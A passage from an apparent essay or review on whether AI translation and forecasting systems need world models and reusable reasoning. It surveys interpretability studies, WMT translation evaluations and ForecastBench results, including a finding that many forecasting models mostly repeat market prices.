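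Points on a circle allow a unified procedure for modular (clock-face) addition. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, and the same rotation works from any starting time. *Assign and Add* (2026) examined a small network that does this kind of sum, and found that the signals entering its neurons almost perfectly matched a formula with one wave for each number:

$$\cos(\omega a+\phi)+\cos(\omega b+\psi)$$

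Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers, $\omega$ makes each wave repeat a whole number of times around the clock, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ shift the waves. By a standard identity, adding two such waves gives a product in which one factor depends only on $a+b$, so the network can compute the sum without a rule for each case. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites evidence both for heuristics and for some general language models using a version of this method.

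Finding heuristics inside a network doesn't by itself show that its reasoning is confined to one subject, because heuristics can be reusable. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared sums written in symbols, in code and as word problems, and found that a shared set of heuristic neurons handled all three. A system that used these neurons for both the rents in a lease and the doses in a prescription would have reusable arithmetic, which is what premise 4 requires in that one area.

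### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, a player who places a disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another of the player's own. A square can change hands many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether a network trained only on such lists represents the state of the board. The network still produced legal moves after researchers removed a quarter of the game tree from its training data.

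The test used probes, which are small programs trained to read a fact from a network's activations. Probes that could combine activations in complicated ways identified the state of a square 88 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 79 percent for simple linear probes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the complicated probes might have computed the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network.

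A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), largely removed the worry that the probe was computing the board itself instead of reading it from the network. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white, and a linear probe can read that easily. Researchers could also change the recorded board by adding to the activations, and the network then chose moves that were legal on the altered board, which the probe's own computation couldn't explain.

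*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) set a harder test. Its comparison programs received facts such as who last played on each square and how long ago, but did not compute which discs had flipped. The evidence for a world model was still strongest when the probe's target was the board relative to the player to move.

However, the network seems to build this board with a bag of heuristics. An invented example of a heuristic is that if the opponent has just taken a corner, the next disc along the edge has probably changed hands. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes two steps, in which the network updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Local rules can do both, so a network can produce and use a world model with a bag of heuristics. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model requires a simple way to read it off the activations, and they note that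 a network can meet this definition while relying on brittle heuristics for some of its predictions.

### Good directions and bad maps

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied networks that give directions in Manhattan, a larger setting than an Othello board, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Such a network might be expected to have something like a street map. The researchers trained the networks on journeys between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, giving them only a start, a destination and a series of turns. One set of networks learned from shortest routes, another from near-shortest routes, and a third from random walks.

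On new pairs of places, the shortest-route network found the true shortest path 97 percent of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing 1 percent of its turns with the legal turn it rated lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 percent. With 10 percent replaced, it fell to 6 percent. The network also often failed to treat two routes to the same corner as equivalent, though the possible ways onward were identical.

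The random-walk network handled detours much better, but Vafa and colleagues still thought its map was incoherent. When they drew the streets implied by its routes, some ran in physically impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. They could identify 99.6 percent of the intersections from its activations with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also edited the activations to represent the network's position as a corner next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from that corner. It never did so without an edit, and did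 so only 8 percent of the time when the edit used random intersections.

The impossible streets came from errors in tracking the current intersection. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, and on long journeys far from the goal, the signal for the current intersection becomes weak enough for another intersection's signal to interfere. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

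This is evidence for a good map in the random-walk network, but not in the other networks. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 percent of intersections to the same standard in the shortest-route network and 17.1 percent in the near-shortest one. Those two networks gave direct routes, while the random-walk network, despite its good map, gave wandering ones because it was trained on wandering journeys.

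The comparison is imperfect because the random-walk network trained on 91 million journeys and the shortest-route network on 2.9 million. Vafa and colleagues' own probe also recovered the current intersection in 91 percent of examples from the shortest-route network, although this average doesn't show how many intersections it identified reliably. Still, these networks are a serious problem for premise 4. A network could score almost perfectly on ordinary journeys with a poor map, and the weakness became obvious only when someone forced it off its usual routes.

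### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also have a good model of the wrong thing. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions extremely well. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between a planet and its sun from their masses and the distance between them:

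$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

They trained the network a little further to predict this force. If it had learned the law, a few examples should have been enough. For our solar system, they gave it 1 percent of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then repeated the exercise on a larger scale and, for each of five samples of solar systems, used software to find the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. The five formulas were all different. In one of them, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of one body's mass and didn't depend on distance. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

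Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses separate heuristics for separate tasks. Its failure to transfer to forces doesn't prove that it does, because it may have had one coherent model that was enough for predicting positions. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits this way before Newton, by describing them as ellipses without any law of force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that networks of this kind learn a geometrical model like Kepler's when their input includes many earlier positions, and a force-based one when it includes only a few. Getting a Newtonian model also took changes to the training setup, such as ones that helped the network treat nearby positions as neighbours.

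The same 2025 paper reports a similar result for Othello. A network trained further to draw the board often drew the wrong one, but that board allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Networks seem to keep the distinctions that help with their training task and lose others. A translation network might therefore distinguish a "bank" that holds money from one that borders a river, because French has different words for them, without having any model of money or rivers.

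### Shared concepts in language models

The networks discussed so far each learned a single narrow domain. Large language models learn from text on many subjects, and the evidence that they share concepts between tasks is much stronger.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of a network with a more readable approximation and follows how recognisable concepts in it influence each other. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated the concept "Texas" before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that concept with "California", the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used much of the same internal machinery for smallness and oppositeness when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French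 and Chinese.

That study also found that the model used something like the overlapping rules for addition. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit. So the same model combined facts about Dallas in two steps and added numbers with heuristics.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, tested more directly whether different computations use the same representations. Global workspace theory proposes that specialised processes in the brain share information by making it available in one common place. To look for an equivalent in language models, the researchers calculated, for each word, which activations make a model more likely to produce that word now or later. They could then read words that a running model represented but had not produced,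 or swap one for another.

In one test, a language model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A representation of "spider" appeared in its activations, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the representation of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed a similar intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, so the "spider" representation was probably not just a representation of the answer "8".

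A unified system should also be able to use one representation for many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. They repeated this with months, animals and number words, using 16 types of question in all. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. These results are some evidence that sharing representations across tasks is common but far from complete. The method covers only concepts that the model can express in a single word or word piece, so this limit may explain some of the failures.

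The workspace typically holds about 25 of these word representations at once and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers suppressed it, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero. Its translations were much worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

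The translation result is the most relevant because it suggests that Sonnet 4.5 translates partly using general-purpose representations. However, it doesn't show that a translator has to work this way, since Sonnet 4.5 is a general model and a system built only for translation might work differently.

Even Sonnet 4.5 doesn't always use the workspace. Researchers gave it passages in Spanish and replaced the representation of "Spanish" in its activations with that of "French". When asked to name the language of the passage, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Information about the original language was still available for routine writing, which evidently didn't depend on the shared representation.

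These experiments come from the company that makes the models. At least one small outside reproduction exists so far. The blog post *J-Space* repeats an example on an open model. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), discusses the findings in relation to consciousness, which is a separate question from whether a translator has to reason.

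### The cost of combining facts

Even if language models use both heuristics and unified reasoning, a translation network could probably manage with a large enough collection of heuristics if all it needed was knowledge. If each hard sentence depends on a single fact, 1,000 facts need about 1,000 rules, and a network has room for far more than that. The network would then have broad knowledge without any common procedure for reasoning from it.

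The difficulty starts when a sentence depends on two facts together. The number of possible pairs among $n$ facts is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so 1,000 facts make 499,500 pairs. They also make about 166 million groups of three. A bag with a separate rule for each combination would soon become impossible to train, because most combinations would never appear in the training data. A system that stored the facts once and had a general way to combine them would need no new rules at all.

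But this count can overstate the number of rules needed, because rules can overlap. There are 501,501 ways to add two whole numbers, counting zero, without the sum exceeding 1,000. That is slightly more than the 499,500 pairs of facts, yet Llama 3 does most of its addition with a few thousand important neurons. Numbers lie on a common scale, so a single rule about everything between 270 and 300 can cover thousands of sums. Facts about tenancy law and the habits of cats share no such scale. But some pairs of facts never matter together, which also reduces the number of rules needed. If only 1 percent of the pairs mattered, about 5,000 rules would be enough.

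The argument for reusable reasoning is therefore strongest for texts that combine facts in new ways, and much weaker for texts that are hard only because they contain obscure names.

Combining known facts is also different from learning a new subject. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that a system can reason well with a model it has acquired but lack a particular way to acquire another. For example, a network that can navigate Manhattan may not be able to learn the streets of Lagos from a description.

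### Testing a working service

To find out which method a translation service uses, someone could test it on sentences that combine two facts it already handles separately. Suppose it handles each fact correctly 95 percent of the time, and each sentence has two possible readings. If it can combine any two facts it handles correctly, and otherwise picks a reading at random, it should get about 95 percent of the sentences right. If it has rules for only a fifth of the pairs and picks at random for the rest, it should get about 60 percent right.

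Customers don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure that a pair is new. They can avoid this problem by putting an invented rule in the text itself:

"At this club, whoever draws a blue card washes up. Jane and Susan drew blue and Fred and George drew green. They washed up after dinner."

The French should use *elles*, and switch to *ils* if the rule says green. No stored fact about blue cards can help. The tester can then swap the names, add more rules, and write versions about leases or laboratory samples. If accuracy depends on the number of steps but not on the subject, the service probably has a reusable procedure. If accuracy is high for card games but near chance for leases with the same structure, separate rules are more likely.

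A developer can also swap one concept for another in the system's activations and check whether its translations of many different sentences change consistently. This is worth doing even if the system fails the card test, because it could have a sound way of combining facts but apply it to the wrong ones. The Manhattan network similarly produced impossible streets despite having a good internal map.

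## Translation

A translator has to decide more than whether to use *ils* or *elles*. If a landlord emails "Can you come on Tuesday?" in English, a translator into French has to use *tu* for a friend and *vous* for a stranger, and the email may not show which the reader is. "Consideration" in an English contract means what each side gives in exchange, not thoughtfulness, and the translator should use the same French term for it on page 40 as on page 1. Sometimes the translator has to replace a joke altogether. Astérix's dog is Idéfix in French, from *idée fixe*, and his English translators renamed him Dogmatix, which keeps the suggestion of stubbornness and includes the word "dog".

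These decisions draw on different abilities. Using a term consistently mostly takes memory, and a translator who recognises that a passage is about law can look up the right term in a legal dictionary. Choosing between *tu* and *vous* requires guessing how two people know each other, and coming up with the name Dogmatix took inventiveness.

### The box in the pen

The best-known argument that translation needs broad knowledge concerns words with more than one meaning. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation at MIT, made it in his 1960 survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*. In his example, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the text then says, "The box was in the pen." English speakers know at once that "pen" means a playpen here. Bar-Hillel thought they know this because a toy box is too big to fit in a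 writing pen, and that no imaginable program would work out which meaning was intended.

Bar-Hillel considered giving the machine a universal encyclopedia and called the idea "utterly chimerical". Besides the problem of storage, he objected that people infer many facts when they need them instead of storing each one. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on for ever. He therefore claimed that translation takes both broad knowledge and reasoning, which is premise 4. He concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible and that researchers should build tools for human translators instead.

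However, a program can translate his sentence correctly without knowing any sizes, because the nearby words "toy" and "Little John" both go with playpens more often than with ink. A fairer test would keep the associations the same and change only the size. For example, if a novelist's lost needle turns up "in the pen", the pen could be the writing kind, but it couldn't be if she had lost a typewriter.

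In 2020, Jie He and colleagues built a test of this kind and named their paper after the example, *The Box is in the Pen*. The test has 1,200 Chinese sentences, each with a sensible English translation and one that conflicts with common sense. Neural translation systems chose the sensible version at most 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They got both sentences of a matched pair right at most 31 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. These systems had learned mainly from paired sentences in the two languages, and they translated ordinary text well.

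Large language models do better on ambiguous words. Vivek Iyer and colleagues reported in 2023 that these models matched or beat leading translation systems in four of five language directions when given some examples or extra training. Large language models also handle Bar-Hillel's sentence easily, though that is weak evidence because many textbooks and papers discuss it.

### From phrase tables to shared representations

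Until 2016, Google Translate worked mostly from a huge table of phrases. Its developers extracted matching phrases from texts available in two languages, counted how often each pair occurred, and had the program assemble a likely sentence from these phrases. The table was a practical version of the lookup table in premise 3, with phrases as entries instead of whole texts.

The neural system that replaced Google's phrase-based one reads the whole sentence into a series of activations and then produces the translation one word piece at a time. In Google's 2016 paper on the system, people compared the two systems' translations of isolated, simple sentences side by side, and the neural system made an average of 60 percent fewer errors.

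Google soon extended this to many languages with a single network. Melvin Johnson and colleagues added a marker at the start of each input to indicate the target language and otherwise left the design unchanged. The network could then translate between languages without having trained on paired text for them. For example, it could translate Portuguese into Spanish after training on Portuguese-English and English-Spanish text.

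Johnson and colleagues plotted the network's activations for 74 sets of sentences with the same meaning in English, Japanese and Korean. The sentences clustered by meaning instead of by language. The researchers called this early evidence of an interlingua, a representation of meaning that doesn't belong to any one language. But the sharing was incomplete. In another of their models, many Portuguese-to-Spanish translations fell outside the region that the other translations shared, and translations further from that region tended to be worse.

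An interlingua is much less than a world model. The network could represent "The box was in the pen" the same way in English and Korean and still represent the pen as a writing instrument instead of an enclosure.

### The claim of human parity

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had achieved human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They meant that bilingual raters, scoring one sentence at a time, gave the system scores that did not differ significantly from those they gave human translations.

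Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators as judges. When the judges saw single sentences, they said the machine conveyed the meaning better 50 percent of the time and the human 41 percent. When they saw whole documents, they preferred the human 52 percent of the time and the machine 37 percent. Some of the machine's mistakes are visible only in a whole document. In one article, it translated the name of a single service as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

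Antonio Toral and colleagues found other problems in 2018. About half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which makes them simpler and easier to translate back. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better. Expert judges also found a larger gap between human and machine translations than non-experts did.

A 2020 study in *Nature Communications* met several of these objections. Martin Popel and colleagues tested CUBBITT, an English-Czech translation system, on news written by English speakers, and let judges read each sentence in context. The judges found that CUBBITT preserved the meaning significantly better than a professional agency did, but that the agency's translations were more fluent.

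CUBBITT was trained only on Czech and English text and was the same general type of system as those that did little better than guess on He and colleagues' test. Nobody ran that test on CUBBITT, and the languages are different, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, CUBBITT looks like a system that beat working professionals on average without handling rare cases. This counts against premise 2, at least for professionals working at ordinary agency standard.

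### The WMT evaluations

Researchers have compared translation systems every year since 2006 at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, originally a workshop). By 2024 its main test had become too easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100 out of 100, and that the top systems made almost no mistakes translating English to Spanish. For the 2025 test, the organisers used a program that predicts how hard a text is to translate and kept the hardest news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts.

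*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares machine translations with human ones. For most languages, judges marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage out of 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall among the machines and matched or beat the human translation in ten language pairs. Human translations were in the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that included them.

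| Languages | Judges | Human translation | Best machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | Professional translators | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | Professional translators | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | Professional translators or linguists | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Chinese | Professional translators or linguists | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | One judge from a university pool | 82.8 | 90.7 |
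| English to Russian | Paid bilingual crowd workers | 70.5 | 83.4 |

The choice of judges may matter as much as it did in 2018. The human translation was in the top group in five of the six language pairs judged by professional translators or linguists, and in one of the nine judged by crowd workers or the university pool. The languages differed too, so this doesn't prove that the judges caused the difference. The human translations also weren't the best people can do. Kocmi and colleagues note that professionals prepared them, but without the level of revision that a sworn or published translation would get.

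One of Gemini's ten successes was in Maasai, where it scored 9.8 and the human translation scored 9.6. Both scores are so low that this success means little. In Egyptian Arabic, Gemini scored 60.6 and the human translation 78.5. Systems often wrote the formal Arabic used in newspapers instead of Egyptian Arabic.

Speech was the hardest material, probably because the systems often worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors. Specialised tests also showed weaknesses with non-standard spelling, technical terms and grammatical gender. WMT's (2026) call for systems that handle terminology describes general translation as near human level for widely used languages, but says that scientific, technical and legal translation is far from that level. Systems handle terminology almost perfectly in single sentences but much less well across a document.

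The 2026 test was harder still. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that texts would come with instructions on how to translate them, and added languages such as Kazakh and Northern Sámi. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, compared one system's errors on the 2024 and 2026 tests. For widely used languages, the 2024 test was nearly solved but the 2026 test was not, although the judges differed slightly between the two.

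*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the 2026 results from the published ratings. Translations people wrote from scratch came first overall. Machine translations corrected by people came second or eighth, depending on whether the calculation averaged over documents or passages. The strongest machine systems included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and several systems built for the competition. The overall order is only a rough guide, because just six of the 16 language pairs in this analysis had human translations and the judges rated different systems on different passages.

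Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with a video or screenshot. Some of people's remaining advantage may therefore come from hearing and seeing the original.

Automatic scores can't settle the question. The evaluation program in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the corrected translations first and the ones written from scratch in the middle. Kanojia and colleagues found that common scoring programs sometimes rated fluent Russian above a correct Kazakh translation when the user had asked for Kazakh.

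### Against the best translators

None of these studies compares machines with the best translators working carefully and with time to revise. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machines now surpass the human reference on measures of accuracy, but also that rankings vary with the method of judging. There is good evidence that machines can beat competent professional work on some texts, but much less evidence that they are superhuman in the sense used here.

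Literary text received the highest machine scores at WMT in 2025, though people might be expected to stay ahead in fiction. However, the English source was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers hadn't selected it for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues also warn that judges who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice.

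One researcher with translation experience tried to correct for this on 40 documents in Serbian by marking especially idiomatic passages as well as errors. These passages made up about 4 percent of the words in the human translation and 3.5 percent in Gemini's. Gemini made fewer errors and still did better overall, although this was one person's judgement.

Published literature has been a harder test. Katherine Thai and colleagues (2022) found that translators preferred published human translations of paragraphs from world literature to Google Translate's versions 84 percent of the time. In 2024, Minghao Wu and colleagues had a group of language-model agents translate Chinese web novels, and readers preferred the result to the human version. But those readers saw only the English, so they could judge how well it read but not whether it was faithful to the Chinese.

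### Dedicated and general models

The Icelandic results from 2025 are mixed evidence on whether translation depends mainly on broad knowledge. If it does, large general models should beat smaller ones that specialise in translation.

| System | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Large general model | 77.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Large general model | 68.0 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Small language model tuned for translation | 63.2 |
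| TowerPlus-9B | 9 billion parameters, tuned for translation | 57.4 |
| Claude 4 | Large general model | 47.8 |
| TowerPlus-72B | 72 billion parameters, tuned for translation | 46.3 |
| NLLB | Trained for translation only | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion parameters, general | 10.5 |

Claude 4 surely had information about far more subjects than TowerPlus-9B, but it scored almost ten points lower. Tuning for translation also seems to matter a great deal for models of a given size, since TowerPlus-9B scored more than five times as high as Llama. The best system in Chinese was Algharb, which Alibaba built on a language model of about 14 billion parameters. It scored 88.4, against 83.8 for Gemini.

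These comparisons can't separate translation skill from broad knowledge, because most of the specialised systems began as general language models. The main exception in the table is NLLB, which Meta released in 2022 for about 200 languages. It did badly in Icelandic, but in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, it scored 75.6, close to the 77.3 scored by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general model.

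The 2026 results favour general models more clearly. Kanojia and colleagues generated translations with seven models and used a scoring program to choose the best for each document. Human judges gave an average of 81.4 when the chosen translation was by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average was 65.2 when it was by an open model, most often the specialised TranslateGemma (27 billion parameters) or HY-MT1.5 (7 billion), although the documents weren't noticeably harder. The comparison is indirect because the scoring program overrated the two specialised models and may have picked some of their worst translations. Those models also ran with their own fixed prompts, so they may have lost marks for not following the instructions that came with the texts.

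### Separating knowledge from bilingual patterns

Even a general language model's skill at translation comes partly from bilingual examples in its training text. Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster (2023) studied PaLM, a general model from Google whose developers hadn't deliberately trained it to translate. Its training text still contained more than 30 million translated pairs, such as web pages with the same sentence in two languages. When the researchers trained smaller versions without the bilingual text, these models translated substantially worse, though the loss was smaller for larger models.

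Simone Conia and colleagues (2024) instead gave a translation system a multilingual database in which to look up names as it translated. They tested it on names and titles that can't be translated word for word, such as *The Catcher in the Rye*, which is *Il giovane Holden* in Italian. The system did 62 percent better than GPT-4 and 129 percent better than NLLB on their measure. Knowledge clearly matters for such text, but a translator can get this kind from a reference work without reasoning about what the title means.

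The best evidence on reasoning is still the near-chance scores on He and colleagues' test, which suggest that a system learns little from paired sentences alone about what fits inside what. The workspace experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also relevant, but it involved only a general model.

Nobody has measured how much of translation quality comes from knowledge, and the answer would depend on the text. For news in widely used languages, bilingual patterns and fluency in the target language seem to account for most of the quality, since CUBBITT could beat an agency on accuracy with little else. Broad knowledge matters more for specialist terms, names, ambiguous sentences and long documents, where the organisers have found current systems weakest or have had to look for harder tests. A system that beat the best translators on such texts would very probably need broad knowledge, though it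 could look some of it up. Whether it would also need reusable reasoning is less certain, because no one has yet shown such a system.

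## Forecasting world events

A forecasting service has an even narrower output than a translator. Asked whether a government will fall, a disease will spread or a court will overturn a verdict, it returns one number, the probability that the event will happen. The questions can cover almost any subject. In early 2026, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran a tournament for AI systems with questions on subjects including elections, nuclear risk, cryptocurrencies, space, law and sport. Forecasting is therefore the strongest candidate for premise 1, that the inputs range over an open domain. Much of a translator's work resembles its training text, whereas a forecaster always has to deal with events that come after its training.

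Forecasting also avoids a problem with scoring translations, because forecasts are checked against events instead of other experts' answers. A forecaster can't store the answers in advance because nobody knows them yet.

Prediction in itself doesn't require broad knowledge. AI weather models have information only about weather. Legg's theorem limits how simple a general predictor can be, but it doesn't specify what the predictor's information must be about. Forecasting world events differs from forecasting weather because no one has a fixed list of measurements from which to predict both an election and a lawsuit.

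### From a question to a probability

Take an invented question: will a government that has just lost its majority fall within six months? A careful forecaster, human or machine, might work through it like this:

1. Base rate. Of 40 similar governments in the past, 10 fell within six months. That is a 25 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 3.
2. Causal factors. The government must pass a budget in that time, and the opposition leads in the polls, so it wants an election. The forecaster judges that these conditions are twice as common before a collapse as otherwise. This doubles the odds to 2 to 3, or 40 percent.
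3. Current news. This morning a small party promised to vote for the budget. The forecaster thinks such a promise is only a third as likely if the government is about to fall, so the odds drop to 2 to 9, or 18 percent.
4. Combination. Two other forecasters, or two more runs of the same program, give 22 and 30 percent. The median is 22.
5. Calibration. In the past, events to which this method gave about 22 percent happened only 15 percent of the time. The final answer is 15 percent.

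The first step requires searching through history and judging which governments count as similar. The second and third require understanding how governments fall. The last two are arithmetic, which a program could do without any information about politics.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

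Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the government survives, the forecast of 15 percent scores $0.15^2$, or 0.0225. If it falls, the forecast scores $0.85^2$, or 0.7225. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Honest forecasts also get the best average score. If the true chance is 15 percent, a forecast of 15 percent scores 0.1275 on average, while a forecast of zero scores 0.15.

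Small differences in this score can reflect large differences in knowledge. Suppose that 100 questions concern unusual events and five of the events happen. A program that assigns 5 percent to every event scores 0.0475, although it can't tell one event from another. A better-informed forecaster assigns 40 percent to ten of the events, four of which happen, and 1 percent to the other ninety, one of which happens. This forecaster scores about 0.034, an improvement of less than 0.014. As with translation, the cases that require the most knowledge may contribute little to the overall score.

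### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records of accuracy. Every two weeks the systems receive 500 yes-or-no questions about the future (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025).

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated records such as economic statistics. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its 30-day average for the previous year. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where the price of a bet indicates how likely bettors think an event is. One of these was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties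 by the end of September.

A statistics program could forecast the number of riots in the Philippines reasonably well from past counts alone. It would have more difficulty forecasting a war between two nuclear powers, because there are few comparable past cases. Success on dataset questions is therefore weaker evidence of a broad world model than success on questions with few precedents.

In October 2025 the superforecasters still led. Their difficulty-adjusted Brier score was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Someone who always says 50 percent would score 0.25. The superforecasters had achieved 68 percent of the possible improvement on that score, and GPT-4.5 had achieved 60 percent. Bastani and colleagues projected that models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

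The gap closed early in that interval. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, ranked a system from Cassi AI first among the AI entries. The institute tested whether each leading system differed from the superforecasters in accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41 percent of the time.

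This failure to find a difference doesn't establish that there isn't one, because a test with few questions will often miss a real gap. The institute described the results as "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance" and warned that the rankings could shift as more events were decided.

AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May, and by July 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions. More surprisingly, Cassi's system had also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

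### Repeating the market price

ForecastBench gives the systems on its main leaderboard the market price from about ten days before the deadline. A system can do well on market questions by repeating this price, because markets are accurate, and doing so requires no information about India or Pakistan. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 more or less did this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and typically differed from them by half a percentage point.

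In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a system would get by repeating the market price. The scores below are on the Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is the Brier score. The index gives 50 to a forecaster who always says 50 percent and 100 to one with perfect foresight.

| Forecasts on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
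|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price the systems received, unchanged | 70.9 |
| The price on the day of the deadline, unchanged | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Most systems would have done better by copying the market's forecasts. Of 527 entries with enough decided questions to analyse, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the few entries that would look good by luck in 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both were significantly more accurate than the market without the correction. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. That argument is weaker for Cassi's system, because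 the institute singled it out for a high rank that depended partly on the same questions.

Copying the market price can't by itself explain Cassi's score, which is better than even the more recent price would earn. Its system may have started from the price and adjusted it, but the superforecasters also had the price and could have done the same. One of them wrote that a market price of 36 percent seemed about right. Cassi's lead over them is only about 0.005 Brier points, while the margin of uncertainty on each score is about 0.017 either way.

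A preprint from Vaticinus Research, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), reached a more negative conclusion. It found that over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading models added almost no information to the market price, and the amount didn't increase as the models grew. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added far more. These results fit the 442 entries well but Cassi's less well.

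Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises the same problem in *Not So Fast* (July 2026). It describes how the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market on decisions about US interest rates. The system did as well as the market, but its written explanation for one decision cited heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut in September 2025 at 100 percent while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but a forecast of 100 rather than 92 percent reduces the squared error on one question by only 0.0064, and a single correct forecast is weak evidence of better judgement.

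### Competing with people in the same season

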